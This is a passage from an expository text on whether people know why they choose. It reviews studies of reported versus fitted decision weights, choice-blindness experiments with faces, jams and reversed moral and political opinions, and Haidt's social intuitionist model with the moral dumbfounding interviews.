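Both columns average 0.4. The fitted weights differ from that average by +0.4, +0.2, −0.2 and −0.4, and the reported weights by +0.4, −0.2, +0.2 and −0.4. Multiplying the pairs and adding the products gives 0.16 − 0.04 − 0.04 + 0.16 = 0.24. Two identical lists would have given 0.40, so the correlation is 0.24 ÷ 0.40 = 0.60. The average gap between the columns is 0.20. If she had reported half of every fitted weight, the correlation would have been 1 and the average gap still 0.20, so it helps to look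 at both measures.

### How accurate the choosers were

The average correlation between reported and fitted weights was 0.80 and 0.86 in the two home studies and 0.57 in the film study. The average gaps were 0.13, 0.12 and 0.21, on a scale from −1 to 1. The invented renter, who knew her first priority but confused the next two, did about as well as the average film chooser.

About half of the home choosers used only one attribute, so they needed only to name it to score 1. In the film study, 15 per cent used only one. Without these people, the averages drop to 0.75, 0.82 and 0.52. The scores for homes are still high, so single-attribute choosers are not the main reason people did worse with films.

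People knew less about their method than about their weights. Among the home choosers, 35 and 36 per cent were right about all three shortcuts, as were 47 per cent of the film choosers. Guessing would have produced about 17 per cent.

Morris and colleagues also asked 147 decision scientists to predict the home results. On average, they predicted a correlation of 0.44. Only three predicted 0.80, and nobody predicted more. Their average forecast for the share of participants who would name the full method was 36 per cent, which was almost exactly right. The experts were too pessimistic mainly about weights, and senior faculty were the most pessimistic, predicting an average correlation of 0.32.

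The five studies had 1,144 participants, of whom 723 were choosers and 421 were observers. Each observer watched all 100 choices of one home or film chooser, clicked the option that person had picked, and then reported the weights and method the person seemed to have used. Only observers earned a bonus for accuracy. This was a much harder test for the choosers than the one in Nisbett and Bellows, where observers had only a general description to go on. Even so, the choosers' correlations were higher by 0.17 for homes and 0.25 for films, which puts the observers' at about 0.63 and 0.32. Choosers were also more likely to name the right method, by 24 to 35 per cent.

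Morris and colleagues think introspection is the most likely source of this lead, but do not claim to have proved it. A chooser might instead know from earlier house-hunting that she hates small rooms, and infer her other reasons from similar experience. If so, people with more experience of renting or choosing films should have been more accurate, but they weren't. Observers who were demographically similar to their chooser were no more accurate either, which counts against the idea that choosers rely on theories shared within their social group. Neither result rules out that choosers rely on theories they hold only about themselves.

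It is also unclear what the choosers had access to. A person who decides, after considering a few homes, to choose by size can report that decision later, much as the card sorters in Ericsson and Simon's review could state the rule they were following. This is real knowledge of how she chose, but it is knowledge of a plan, and Nisbett and Wilson always accepted that people know their own plans.

Individual scores ranged from near perfect to worse than chance. The method a person used, the fit of the model and the person's grasp of the questions together explained at most about a quarter of the variation. Morris and colleagues also tried questionnaires on self-reflection and insight, tests of attention and reasoning, and several other measures. None of these, including how insightful people considered themselves, reliably predicted accuracy. But each person's correlation rests on only nine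 pairs of numbers, so noise would exaggerate the spread of scores and could hide a modest link with the questionnaires.

The averages may also somewhat overstate how well people know their own reasons. Of 1,500 people recruited, the researchers excluded 356, including some who failed comprehension questions or gave incoherent answers about which way an attribute swayed them. Careless participants need to be excluded, but some of these people may instead have had little idea how they chose.

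### Other kinds of choice

Cash and Oppenheimer independently developed a similar test with fewer choices. In one study, 825 people made 14 choices among sets of three homes, jobs, colleges or dating partners, described on six attributes. For each attribute, the researchers tested whether people who reported giving it more weight had done so. The average correlation was about 0.5 in all four domains. Even simulated choosers who applied their reported weights perfectly reached only 0.59 to 0.65, probably because 14 choices give only a rough estimate of the weights. The result is therefore hard to compare directly with the much higher one for homes in Morris and colleagues' studies. A later preprint, *Worth the Weight*, gave the same task to language models.

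In another of their studies, 239 people came back a day or two later and chose among new homes. The weights they had reported the first time predicted 82 per cent of their new choices, and the weights fitted to their earlier choices predicted 84 per cent. Guessing would have predicted a third. Both predictions relied on the model for which levels of each attribute a person preferred, so the 82 per cent does not rest on self-reports alone. Even so, the reported weights predicted later choices nearly as well as the fitted weights did, though this does not show that reporting them influenced those choices.

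*What You Bring to the Table* (Farber, 2026), an undergraduate thesis, reports a contrary result. In it, 471 people each made 27 choices between foods that varied on nine attributes, then ranked the attributes. Only 12.9 per cent ranked first the attribute that their choices had favoured most, compared with the 11 per cent expected from random ranking. People may have little insight into their food choices. But 27 choices are few for nine attributes, and Morris and colleagues found in simulations for planning their own studies that they needed about 100. Over half of Farber's participants also showed no systematic strategy, so many of them may have had no stable top attribute to report.

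Outside the laboratory, people choose without a table of attributes in front of them. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards*, studied 1,396 people who said how much they valued seven qualities in an AI system's answers, such as factuality and creativity, and then rated 29,347 answers. Features left out of the survey, including length and formatting, tracked the ratings at least as closely as text measures designed to capture the seven qualities. People who said they valued a quality highly did not favour answers that scored higher on the text measure for it.

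Chen and colleagues give a reason for caution about reading this as a failure of self-knowledge. The same people favoured answers from systems that other participants had perceived as strong on the quality they themselves prized. Someone who values informative answers may reward whatever strikes her as informative, and a text measure can miss that. The match was better when people made concrete requests, as those who asked for shorter answers gave length less weight in their ratings. A low score in this kind of study can therefore mean that the researcher measured the wrong thing. The participants also stated their priorities before rating anything, so they were describing what they value in general, not recalling how they had chosen.

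### How both sets of findings can be true

People's high accuracy in reporting why they chose a home does not by itself contradict the experiments with planted causes. Nisbett and Wilson predicted accurate reports wherever the real causes are plausible and easy to notice, and size is an obvious reason to rent a home. They also predicted that observers would be equally accurate, but newer evidence goes against this prediction, at least for choices among options with listed attributes.

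It also does not show that the stocking shoppers knew what had influenced their choice. Morris and colleagues regard their figures as lower bounds because, they argue, any flaw in the models adds noise and makes people look less accurate. That is reasonable for the nine attributes in the table. But the questionnaire and the model cover only those nine, so participants lose no marks for missing any other influence, such as the side on which an option appeared. The researchers shuffled the sides and excluded anyone who chose the same one more than 80 per cent of the time. A participant with a mild lean towards the right, like the shoppers', could still stay in the study and score 1 without ever noticing the lean.

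Morris, Perlmutter and colleagues (2025), in *Are people aware of biases in their judgment and decision-making?*, have started to score how accurately people report planted influences. They put 727 people through tasks that induce 11 well-known biases, including the halo effect, which made students dislike the cold teacher's accent. They then asked participants whether and how each bias had influenced them. Across the tasks, reports correlated between 0.3 and 0.45 with the actual influence. These correlations are well above zero, which counts against the view that people are simply blind to such effects. They are lower than the figures for homes and films, although differences in tasks and scoring make the comparison rough. Participants were also asked about each bias directly, which is easier than thinking of it unprompted when someone asks for a reason.

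How well people can explain a choice therefore seems to depend on the kind of choice. They do well when the relevant features are named and in front of them, and they compare those features deliberately over many similar cases. They do worse when they are influenced by something they would not think of as a reason. In moral and social choices, unlike choices of homes or films, people may also prefer not to know or admit what swayed them. Morris and colleagues list this among the limits of their studies, which involved low stakes and no moral question.

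The director who hired Tim over Arya could take a version of this test. She might choose between a hundred pairs of candidates, report accurately how much weight she gave experience and interview performance, and score well even though a bias decided the close cases. A researcher could add the candidates' sex to the table and fit a weight to it too. But a director who sees that column can guess what the researcher wants to know, and may choose differently than she would at work.

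## Experiments that swap a choice or reverse an opinion

Researchers need many choices from each person to score people's reports against a fitted model. But they can catch a false reason in a single choice by asking a participant to explain a choice she did not make. Suppose she points to a photograph of a blonde woman, is handed one of a dark-haired woman instead, and says she chose it for the dark hair. That cannot have been her reason, because the woman she chose was blonde.

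### The face experiment

Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and their colleagues at Lund University in Sweden borrowed the method from card magic. Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005), in *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome*, showed 120 people 15 pairs of photographs of women's faces. A trial with a swap went as follows:

1. The experimenter held up two photographs, each with a copy of the other face hidden behind it.
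2. The participant pointed to the face she found more attractive.
3. The experimenter laid the photographs face down and slid the hidden card across the table, covering the real one with his sleeve.
4. The participant picked up the card, and the experimenter asked why she had chosen that face.

Each participant met three swaps. The experimenter also asked for reasons on three ordinary trials, to have something to compare.

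Participants noticed 46 of the 354 swaps (13 per cent) at the time. In interviews afterwards, some said they had noticed other swaps without mentioning them. Counting every kind of detection, the total was no more than 26 per cent. Johansson and colleagues think even these figures are inflated, because a participant who catches one swap starts watching for more. The rate fell when they discarded every trial after a participant's first detection.

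The trick worked even when the faces did not look much alike. Participants noticed swaps no more often when the pairs had an average similarity of 3.4 on a ten-point scale than when they averaged 5.7. They noticed more swaps when they had unlimited time to choose than when they had two or five seconds. But even with unlimited time and dissimilar faces, they noticed no more than 27 per cent of swaps immediately. Before revealing the trick, the experimenters asked participants whether they would notice if someone switched their choice, and almost everyone said yes, according to Strandberg (2020), in *The malleability of political attitudes*.

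People who miss a swap do not necessarily confabulate a reason. Some explanations fitted only the face in the participant's hand, as when someone who had chosen a blonde woman cited dark hair as the reason. Others fitted only the face originally chosen. One participant said "because she smiled" while holding a picture of a solemn woman, which was apparently the reason for the original choice. Many explanations were too general to assign to either face. Someone who says she liked the eyes may be truthfully describing what drew her to the photograph she chose, even though she is now looking at a different one.

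### Real and swapped reasons compared

Johansson and colleagues had three raters score participants' explanations for emotion, detail and certainty, without knowing which came from swaps. The researchers found no difference between explanations of real choices and explanations of choices the participants had never made. Participants were no more likely to be lost for words after a swap, and they did not laugh more. They questioned their own motives more often after a swap, but in only 5 per cent of those explanations.

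Because raters might miss subtler signs, Johansson, Hall and colleagues ran the experiment on another 80 people, as reported in *How something can be said about telling more than we can know* (2006). These participants detected 27.5 per cent of the swaps. After removing the detected swaps and some faulty recordings, the researchers had 228 explanations of real choices and 163 of swapped ones. They counted words that tend to mark features such as uncertainty or emotion, and used latent semantic analysis, which compares texts by the statistical patterns in which words occur together. In case short answers hid a difference, they encouraged some participants to keep talking for up to a minute, which raised the average length from 20 words to 97. They still found very few differences between the two sets of explanations.

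The Lund group boldly infers from this that if people explain real choices just as they explain choices they never made, both kinds of explanation may come from the same process. In *Choice Blindness*, an overview of its work, the group suggests that confabulation could be the norm, in which case the claim that people report their reasons truthfully would need an argument.

Similar wording in swapped and unswapped trials is weak evidence that people also confabulate reasons for choices they really made. People can be equally fluent whether they are right or sincerely mistaken about their reasons. The participant also does much the same task in both kinds of trial, looking at a face and saying what is attractive about it. When the face is the one she chose, the features she names may well be the ones that attracted her. To test this, researchers have to compare people's stated reasons with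 their choices. Morris and colleagues did so, and found that people's reports about why they chose a home were mostly accurate. The similar wording supports the narrower conclusion that listeners cannot identify a confabulated reason by its detail, its warmth or the speaker's confidence.

### Whether people really miss the swap

Participants may have noticed that something was wrong and kept quiet out of politeness. Johansson told the BPS Research Digest that interviews after the experiment confirmed the effect was real and that people had not just been afraid to speak up. But a participant who is too polite to contradict an experimenter during the task may also be too polite afterwards. *Magic on the Menu*, an article about magic with food and drink, reports that the trick works better when a person hands over the card than when the images change on a computer screen. Politeness would explain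 that difference, but so would trust, because people have good reason to believe that a card they watched cross the table is the one they pointed to. The effect also occurs on screens, so politeness towards a person across the table cannot explain all of it.

Pupils widen when people are surprised, so Grassi, Hoeppe and colleagues (2025), in *Restoring sight in choice blindness*, measured pupil dilation to find out whether participants detect swaps without saying so. They present evidence for such covert detection from both pupils and behaviour. Wider pupils could mean that participants knew about the swap and played along, in which case they were not confabulating. But pupils could also widen in response to a mismatch that never reached awareness, and then the participants' explanations were still sincere.

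In 2013, Claire Petitmengin and colleagues repeated the face experiment, but for some choices an interviewer guided participants through a careful recall of how they had chosen. Participants detected more of the swaps after these interviews. So missed swaps don't reflect a fixed limit on what people can know about a choice, and the usual procedure, which gives them a few seconds and then an abrupt question, may make them perform worse than they can. But recalling a choice in detail also strengthens the memory of which face it was, so detecting more swaps doesn't show that participants knew why they had chosen it.

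People can also make the opposite mistake. In *The right face at the wrong place*, Vogel, Hall and colleagues (2024) found that participants very confidently rejected outcomes they had wanted if they had reached them through an incorrect action. Their later preferences also changed. People may decide whether a result is theirs partly by checking that it followed from the movement they meant to make, without comparing it closely with what they wanted. In the card trick, the participant points at a photograph and receives a card from that spot, which passes this check even though the face is wrong.

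### From jam to moral principles

In 2010, the Lund group repeated the swap in a supermarket. Shoppers tasted two jams or smelled two teas, said which they preferred, and then explained their choice while sampling what they thought was the same one again. Each jar held one option at each end, and the experimenters had secretly turned the jars over, so shoppers were sampling the option they had rejected. Most did not notice, even with flavours as different as cinnamon-apple and grapefruit. Researchers have found the same effect with objects that people judge by touch and with monetary gambles. A 2026 study tried swaps on people comparing AI systems' answers and on the models themselves.

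*Self-Relevance Does Not Moderate Choice Blindness in Adolescents and Children* reports that the effect did not shrink when the choice mattered more to the person making it. This is evidence against the idea that people miss these swaps because they barely had a preference, which is plausible when they are choosing between strangers' faces or jams. Adults' moral convictions are a harder test of whether choice blindness persists when people care about the choice.

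Hall, Johansson and Strandberg (2012), in *Lifting the Veil of Morality*, asked people in a park to fill in a survey on a clipboard. The 160 volunteers rated 12 statements from 1 (completely disagree) to 9 (completely agree). About half of them rated general principles, such as whether an action that might harm the innocent can still be permissible. The others rated issues then in the Swedish news, such as sheltering immigrants whom the government had ordered to leave.

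The statements on the first page were printed on a slip of paper lightly glued over another set. When a participant folded that page behind the clipboard, the slip stuck to a patch of stronger glue and came off. She later turned back to the page, where her ratings were now beside the hidden set, in which two of the statements she was about to discuss had been reversed. If she had marked 8 for the statement that the government ought to forbid mass surveillance of e-mail, her 8 was now beside a statement that the government ought to permit it, which is equivalent to a 2 on the original. The experimenter asked her to read the statement aloud, checked her position by asking "so you do agree that…?", and invited her to explain it.

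Participants who rated principles corrected 34 per cent of the reversals on the spot. In interviews afterwards, they said that something had felt wrong about a further 8 per cent according to the article's text, or 11 per cent according to its table. Those who rated current issues corrected 49 per cent on the spot and reported hardly any more later. Participants therefore accepted roughly half of the reversals, but 69 per cent of them accepted at least one, because nearly everyone had two chances to do so. Almost nobody suspected a trick. People who noticed a problem assumed that they had misread the statement or marked the wrong end of the scale.

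People might accept a reversed statement through inattention, so what they said in its defence matters more. Three raters read the transcripts without knowing the original ratings and judged what position each speaker was taking. Their judgments correlated 0.71 with the reversed rating when participants had accepted a reversal, and 0.59 with the real rating when the statement was unaltered. People argued for the reversed view about as strongly as their rating implied. On at least one statement, 53 per cent of participants argued for the opposite of their original view clearly enough that all three raters agreed. Careless reading cannot explain that result, because someone who mistook the reversed statement for the original would have defended their original view.

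The politeness objection is also weaker for the survey than for the card trick, because a participant can say "I must have ticked the wrong box" without accusing anyone. The experimenters told people that there was no time limit, that they had no moral or political agenda, and that they would not judge anyone's opinions. Afterwards they asked increasingly pointed questions about whether anything had seemed odd, which gave embarrassed participants an easy way to claim that they had noticed. Participants were still under some pressure to agree, because backing out takes a little more effort than going along when an experimenter reads your position back to you and waits for a yes.

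Weak opinions explain some of the result but not all of it. The more strongly people had agreed or disagreed with a statement, the more likely they were to correct its reversal. But even when they accepted a reversal, their original ratings were typically well away from neutral. Those ratings averaged 2.8 or 7.2, depending on which side people had taken, and the reversal moved them 4.4 points. Even when people had chosen 1 or 9, the ends of the scale, they missed 31 per cent of the reversals. People who described their moral opinions in general as strong were no better at catching them.

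Hall and colleagues are reluctant to conclude that an opinion someone can lose in this way was never real, because that would mean about half the Swedish population had no articulate views on the most visible moral issues of the day. A less drastic possibility is that many people lean one way on surveillance or immigration without having settled what they think of any particular statement about it, so they can find something to say for either side. Hall and colleagues regard this flexibility as partly a virtue, and ask why anyone should want to hold extreme views on something as complicated as the Israeli-Palestinian conflict.

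They also note that the result fits poorly with theories that moral judgments come from gut feelings and the reasons follow. The participants did produce reasons after the fact, but if they had also had a strong feeling about each statement, the reversed version should have felt wrong.

Tania Lombrozo, a psychologist outside the group, called the experiment careful, but told Corbyn in *People Can Be Tricked into Reversing Their Opinions on Morality* that she would like to see it repeated with more varied participants and with judgments that guide everyday behaviour, such as the ethics of eating meat. It would be much more surprising if someone who had given up meat on principle failed to notice that her view had been reversed, because she has acted on it at every meal.

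### Votes in Sweden and Argentina

In the week before the 2010 Swedish general election, Hall and colleagues (2013) secretly altered people's answers to a political survey, then told them which political camp their total score placed them in. Participants accepted more than half of the altered answers as their own, and the researchers concluded that the procedure could strongly influence how people intended to vote. Voting connects an opinion with an act, but the study measured only the intentions participants stated to an experimenter. The experimenters also explained the trick soon afterwards and showed participants their original answers, so the study could not test whether any change in their politics outlasted the conversation.

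An Argentine study did not find the effect on voting. Rieznik, Moscovich and colleagues (2017), in *A massive experiment on choice blindness in political decisions*, altered people's answers to political statements both face to face and online, and saw no change in voting intentions. People's confidence and level of agreement did distinguish opinions that were easy to manipulate from those that were very hard to, which supports the view that weak opinions are the vulnerable ones. Women were harder to manipulate than men, although the Swedish studies of faces and moral opinions had found no sex difference.

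Participants in Argentina were less confident about altered answers than about unaltered ones, even when they had not noticed the alteration. Rieznik and colleagues call this "unconscious detection of self-deception". If they are right, people who defend a view they never held may have some sense that it does not fit them. A simpler possible explanation is that people mostly miss alterations to answers they were unsure of from the start, because they notice a change more readily when they were sure of the original. Those answers would show lower confidence even if nobody had detected anything, unless the comparison allowed for original confidence. The jam and tea experiment does not support unconscious detection either, since undetected swaps did not affect shoppers' confidence in their choices.

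### Whether a defended opinion lasts

These experiments leave open whether the effect lasts after the participant goes home. In *False Beliefs and Confabulation Can Lead to Lasting Changes in Political Attitudes* (2018), Strandberg, Sivén and colleagues followed students at Lund for about a week. The students used a tablet to rate 12 proposals on health care, education and the environment, such as whether the state should take schools back from local councils. The experimenter then went over four of the answers with each student, two of which the tablet had moved to the opposite side of the scale. Half of the students only read out the statement and said where their rating stood, while the other half also explained why they held that view. Anyone could change an answer by pressing a button on the screen. All the students rated the same proposals again on paper a few minutes later, and once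 more after about a week.

The first experiment had 140 participants, and 232 took part in a second that repeated it. In both, participants accepted about half of the altered answers. The table gives the percentage of later answers that fell on the opposite side of the scale from the original answer.

| Kind of answer | Experiment 1, minutes later | Experiment 1, a week later | Experiment 2, minutes later | Experiment 2, a week later |
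|---|---|---|---|---|
| Altered and accepted | 73 | 41 | 67 | 47 |
| Altered and corrected | 10 | 10 | 6 | 8 |
| Never altered | 11 | 12 | 13 | 17 |

Opinions that nobody had tampered with stayed stable, which makes the shift in the others more striking. Some of the accepted answers would have crossed the midpoint anyway, because people had started out less confident of them than of the ones they corrected, but that could hardly explain a gap this large.

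Some participants explained the false ratings they had accepted, while others only acknowledged them. When both groups rated the proposals again minutes later, the explainers' answers had moved about 50 per cent further. After a week, the explainers' answers were still about 20 points from their original ratings on a 100-point scale, compared with about 10 points for the others.

We can be less certain that giving reasons caused the difference. Students were randomly assigned to explain their answers or not, but accepting a false answer was not random. Students who had to give reasons corrected somewhat more of the alterations, 53 against 44 per cent in the first experiment and 56 against 46 in the second. These differences could be due to chance, but if they are real, the uncorrected answers in the two groups came from different mixtures of people and opinions. When Strandberg and colleagues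 included the corrected answers too, asking for reasons made no statistically significant difference to how far altered opinions moved. Asking for reasons may help some people notice the alteration and commit the rest more firmly to the false answer.

In the second experiment, the time people spent explaining an accepted answer, from about half a minute to over four minutes, had no detectable relation to how far their opinions moved. One might expect a relation if arguing for a view strengthens it. Among people who eventually corrected the answer, those who had taken longer shifted more towards the false position. After watching them, Strandberg and colleagues suspect that they often began to argue for the answer before they realised it was wrong, and that even this abandoned argument had some effect.

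These results fit poorly with Bortolotti and Sullivan-Bissett's conjecture that giving reasons fixes a preference only where there was none before. The students had stable political opinions, and false reasons apparently shifted those opinions for at least a week. The effect was less durable for strangers' faces, about which people have no earlier opinion. Strandberg and colleagues report that the change in face preferences found by Taya, Gupta and colleagues (2014), in *Manipulation Detection and Preference Alterations in a Choice Blindness Paradigm*, had disappeared after a week. The conjecture may still hold in a weaker form, since the students mostly accepted alterations to views they had been less sure of.

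Strandberg and colleagues explain the change by self-perception, the idea that people work out their own attitudes partly by observing what they have said and done. A student who believes that she rated a proposal favourably has some evidence that she favours it, and hearing herself argue for it gives her more. Arguing for it to someone else may also feel like a public commitment, and the experiment cannot separate these explanations. On either one, a reason that played no part in the original answer can influence the next, although marking a questionnaire is only a minor form of behaviour. Strandberg and colleagues say that little is known about whether false feedback about a person's values would change her behaviour, for example by making her more generous. Philosophers have based accounts of self-knowledge on the idea that reasons shape the person who gives them.

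### Misreporting a choice or changing it

The case of Anna, who asked for chocolate ice cream and then defended vanilla, can be read in two ways. In what Bortolotti and Sullivan-Bissett call "choice error", she still prefers chocolate and is wrong about both her choice and her preference. In what they call "choice change", believing that she chose vanilla has made her prefer it. She then reports her present preference correctly, but does not realise that it is new or what caused it.

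The readings predict different answers if Anna's mother offers both flavours again. Anna should ask for chocolate if she only misidentified her choice, because her old preference is intact, and for vanilla if she changed her mind. The evidence from faces favours a change of mind, since participants who saw the same pair again tended to pick the face they had defended. Bortolotti and Sullivan-Bissett also think that we should take people at their word unless there is good reason not to. In everyday life, we don't usually conclude that a friend lacks self-knowledge because she liked a different jam last week.

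But a second choice does not settle the matter. Johansson, Hall and Sikstrom found that people often later remembered the swapped picture as the one they had chosen. Someone with that false memory might pick the same picture again to be consistent, even if she would otherwise prefer the other one. The second choice also comes after she has given her reasons, so it cannot show whether her preference had already changed when she gave them. She may have been wrong about her choice at first, then come to prefer the swapped picture by defending it. This sequence fits the self-perception account well, and both readings would then be true at different moments.

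Neither reading fully explains the political experiments. If the students had merely misidentified their answers, most should have returned to their original side within minutes, but they did not. If they had fully changed their minds, most should have stayed on the new side, but a week later more than half of the accepted answers were back on the original side. Strandberg and colleagues note that, minutes after the alteration, the average answer was about halfway between the original rating and the false one. They suggest that people were combining a real record of what they thought with a planted one. Bortolotti and Sullivan-Bissett themselves doubt that one interpretation will explain every case.

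Participants holding the wrong photograph often spoke in the past tense, saying "I chose her because…". They may have come to prefer that face, and their reasons may be true of that new preference. But when they cited a feature that only that face had, their explanation of the earlier choice was still false, because the feature could not have produced that choice.

The readings give different reasons for caution about professed values. One participant wanted the government to forbid mass surveillance and then argued for permitting it. If she misidentified her view, she is still against surveillance, and anyone who believes what she says about her values is misinformed. If she changed her view, she can be believed, and her endorsement is as genuine as any other she could give at that moment. But she does not know that a slip of paper caused the change, and a week later she may well be against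 surveillance again.

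## The social intuitionist model and interviews about harmless taboos

In the Swedish morality survey, participants defended positions that the researchers had secretly reversed, so their reasons could not have produced their original answers. When people defend their own verdicts, it is much harder to tell whether the reasons came first. Haidt (2001), in *The Emotional Dog and Its Rational Tail*, argued that the reasons usually come afterwards. On his view, people see at once that an act is wrong, and look for reasons when they have to justify themselves. He offered this as a plausible alternative to the theory then dominant in moral psychology, not as an established fact, because much of his evidence came from research on other kinds of judgment. He was describing how people judge, not recommending that they judge this way.

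### The view Haidt opposed

Supporters of the dominant theory, rationalism, thought people reach moral verdicts mainly by reasoning. Its leading figure, Lawrence Kohlberg, interviewed children and adults about dilemmas. In the best known, a man called Heinz must decide whether to steal a drug that may save his dying wife. Kohlberg found that children first judge acts by the consequences for themselves, and reason in more sophisticated ways as they learn to see a situation from other people's perspectives. He thought sympathy might influence their thinking, but that they decided by conscious reasoning. In another widely used version of the theory, Elliot Turiel and his colleagues held that people consider whether an act causes harm or injustice, or violates someone's rights, before they class it as a moral wrong.

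Both groups took the reasons people give in interviews as evidence of how they reached their verdicts. Haidt objected that such evidence cannot show whether the reason or the verdict came first. For example, Turiel's group had found that people who think life begins at conception generally oppose abortion, and concluded that the belief leads to the verdict. But someone who already feels that abortion is wrong might adopt the belief to support the feeling, and the researchers would see the same correlation.

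In 1993, Haidt, Koller and Dias tried to separate harm from wrongness. They told Americans and Brazilians about acts designed to be offensive but harmless, such as eating one's dead pet dog or cleaning a toilet with the national flag. Most participants agreed that nobody was hurt, yet they usually called the acts wrong. Their answers about whether watching the act would bother them predicted their verdicts better than their answers about harm did.

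### Six links in one disagreement

Haidt defines a moral intuition as a judgment that comes to mind suddenly, with a feeling of good or bad, and without any awareness of having weighed evidence or drawn a conclusion. He defines moral reasoning as the conscious, deliberate processing of information about people, in which the reasoner is aware of at least some of the steps. He counts both as kinds of cognition, so he is not contrasting emotion with thought.

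His model connects the two through six links. In one of his examples, a friend complains about how a man called Robert has treated her. Suppose the friend is Nadia, Robert told their manager about her illness, and she is describing this to Leo, who likes them both.

1. *Intuitive judgment.* As soon as Nadia finds out, she feels that Robert has betrayed her.
2. *Post hoc reasoning.* She then searches for points that support this verdict. Robert had promised to say nothing, and she could have lost her job.
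3. *Reasoned persuasion.* She gives Leo these reasons. Haidt thinks that if they persuade him, they do so by making him feel something new, perhaps when he pictures colleagues whispering about her, and not by the force of their logic.
4. *Social persuasion.* Leo was leaning her way before she gave any reasons, because she is his friend and she is upset.
5. *Reasoned judgment.* Later, Leo argues himself into a different verdict. He thinks that people may break a confidence to prevent serious harm. Nadia's illness made it dangerous for her to drive the company van, so Robert was entitled to speak. What Robert did may still feel like a betrayal to Leo, even while he says that it was justified.
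6. *Private reflection.* Leo might instead imagine himself in Robert's place, watching a friend take a risk she will not admit to. This gives him a new intuition that competes with his first one. He may go with the stronger feeling, or use a principle to choose between them.

If Leo goes back to Nadia and defends Robert, his reasons may give her a new intuition, and the process starts again. Haidt expects friends to converge, especially if one had no strong feeling at the start. When two people begin with strong, opposite intuitions, as many do in arguments about abortion, he expects reasons to have little effect or to drive them further apart.

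The first four links are the core of the model. Haidt thinks people seldom use the other two, because they rarely question their own attitudes in private. He expects reasoned judgment mainly when the first intuition is weak and the person has attention to spare, and suspects it is common only among philosophers.

### Why Haidt doubted that reasoning causes verdicts

Haidt gives four reasons for his doubt. The first is evidence that people evaluate almost everything they encounter quickly and automatically. For instance, observers who watch five seconds of someone's behavior form almost the same impression as observers who watch for much longer. If moral judgment resembles other judgment, a quick process could produce most of it.

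Haidt adds that people reason in a biased way when they have something to defend. In a 1979 study, students with strong opinions on the death penalty read research on both sides. They accepted the evidence for their own side uncritically and looked much harder for faults in the evidence against it. Haidt compares people who reason this way to lawyers defending a client. He allows that people can reason objectively if they have time, want to be accurate and have no verdict to protect. Interviews about hypothetical, unemotional dilemmas may create those conditions, and so make moral judgment look more reasoned than it usually is.

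Haidt also extends Nisbett and Wilson's argument to morality. If people explain their behavior with shared theories about causes, they may justify their moral verdicts with shared norms about what is wrong. Young children often say that an act is wrong because the person will be punished. Yet Turiel found that they also call hitting wrong when nobody punishes it, so they are not applying the rule they cite. Haidt thinks that adults similarly mistake their justifications for the causes of their verdicts. He calls this the "wag-the-dog illusion", with the verdict as the dog and the reasoning as its tail.

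Nisbett and Wilson's results do not show that people also invent their moral reasons. Fine (2006), in *Is the emotional dog wagging its rational tail, or chasing it?*, points out that if conscious reasoning did produce a verdict, the person who cites that reasoning is presumably right. Morris and colleagues' findings also suggest that people can often report what influenced them when they compare options deliberately.

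Haidt's remaining evidence is about how people behave. People who score higher on tests of moral reasoning behave somewhat better, but intelligence may explain the connection. Two studies of people known for exceptional moral commitment found that they reasoned no better than others on tests like Kohlberg's. Psychopaths know the rules and understand the harm they do, but do not care. Patients with damage to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, an area behind the bridge of the nose, still know moral rules but lose much of their emotional response to the world, and they make disastrous decisions in real life.

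These findings suggest that reasoning alone does not move people to behave well, but they are less relevant to how people reach moral verdicts. The brain-damaged patients may even be a problem for Haidt's model, since he reports that they solve hypothetical moral dilemmas normally. Apparently people can reach ordinary verdicts about such dilemmas without the usual feelings.

### The dumbfounding interviews

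The best-known evidence for the model comes from interviews with 31 University of Virginia students, which Haidt, Fredrik Björklund and Scott Murphy reported in 2000. In one story used in the interviews, a brother and sister, Julie and Mark, are on holiday from college and decide to have sex because they think it would be interesting and fun. Julie is taking birth control pills and Mark uses a condom. They enjoy it, keep it secret, decide not to do it again, and feel closer afterwards. In another, a vegetarian laboratory assistant takes home a piece of a human corpse and eats it.

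For comparison, the interviewers also asked about the Heinz dilemma and made two requests with no moral content. They briefly dipped a sterilised cockroach in juice and asked students to drink it. They also asked students to sign a piece of paper, which had no legal force, selling their soul for two dollars.

The interviewer argued against whatever a student said to condemn Julie and Mark. If she mentioned inbreeding, he pointed to the contraception, and if she predicted emotional harm, he reminded her that the story ruled it out. The interviewers also told students that an act is not wrong just because it is disgusting. The researchers recorded whether students changed their verdicts, how often they dropped an argument, whether they frowned in self-doubt, and whether they declared the act "just wrong" without support. They also noted when students admitted that they could not explain their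 verdicts, such as by saying "I don't know, I can't explain it, I just know it's wrong."

At first, 20 per cent of the students said it was all right for Julie and Mark to make love. By the end 32 per cent said so, a net change of about four people. The other 68 per cent still did not accept the act. Haidt called students morally dumbfounded if they held to their verdict after running out of reasons.

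No journal published the study, which circulated as a manuscript and in a report series from Lund University. Many readers know it only from Haidt's summaries or from critics. Royzman, Kim and Leeman (2015), in *The curious tale of Julie and Mark*, read its results as implying a dumbfounding rate of 68 per cent, but that figure covers everyone who still objected, whether or not they admitted they had no reason. According to Stanley, Yin and Sinnott-Armstrong (2019), in *A reason-based explanation for moral dumbfounding*, the rate in a later study by Haidt and Matthew Hersh ranged from 7 to 60 per cent depending on the story and the participants' politics.

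### From a failed defence to a missing reason

Suppose a student says she cannot explain her verdict. To count this as evidence for Haidt's model, we have to infer that she has no reason for the verdict, and then that no reason produced it, but either inference can be wrong.

An interviewee may have a reason that she cannot put into words at that moment, or she may have stated one that the interviewer refused to count. "Incest is wrong" is a general principle, and someone who condemns Julie and Mark for breaking it is reasoning, if only briefly. Haidt's group classed such statements as unsupported declarations, but Royzman and colleagues argue that they may be shorthand for the view that some acts are wrong whatever their consequences. Stanley and colleagues suggest that students may have assumed the interviewer wanted something more.

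The cockroach task has a similar problem. Drinking juice that has had a cockroach in it is unpleasant, which is a good reason to refuse even if the cockroach was sterile. Royzman and colleagues also point out that Haidt later developed a theory in which purity is one of the foundations of morality. One item on his questionnaire states that people should not do disgusting things even if nobody is harmed. A student who accepts that item has a moral reason to condemn Julie and Mark, but the interviewers in 2000 had ruled that reason out.

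Even a student who has no reason now may once have had one. She might have learned years ago that incest damages families, then forgotten the argument but kept the verdict, like the spinach eater in Shanks and Newell's example. The critics also have a problem, because a student who gives an excellent reason when asked may have found it only after reaching her verdict.

### People who do not believe the story

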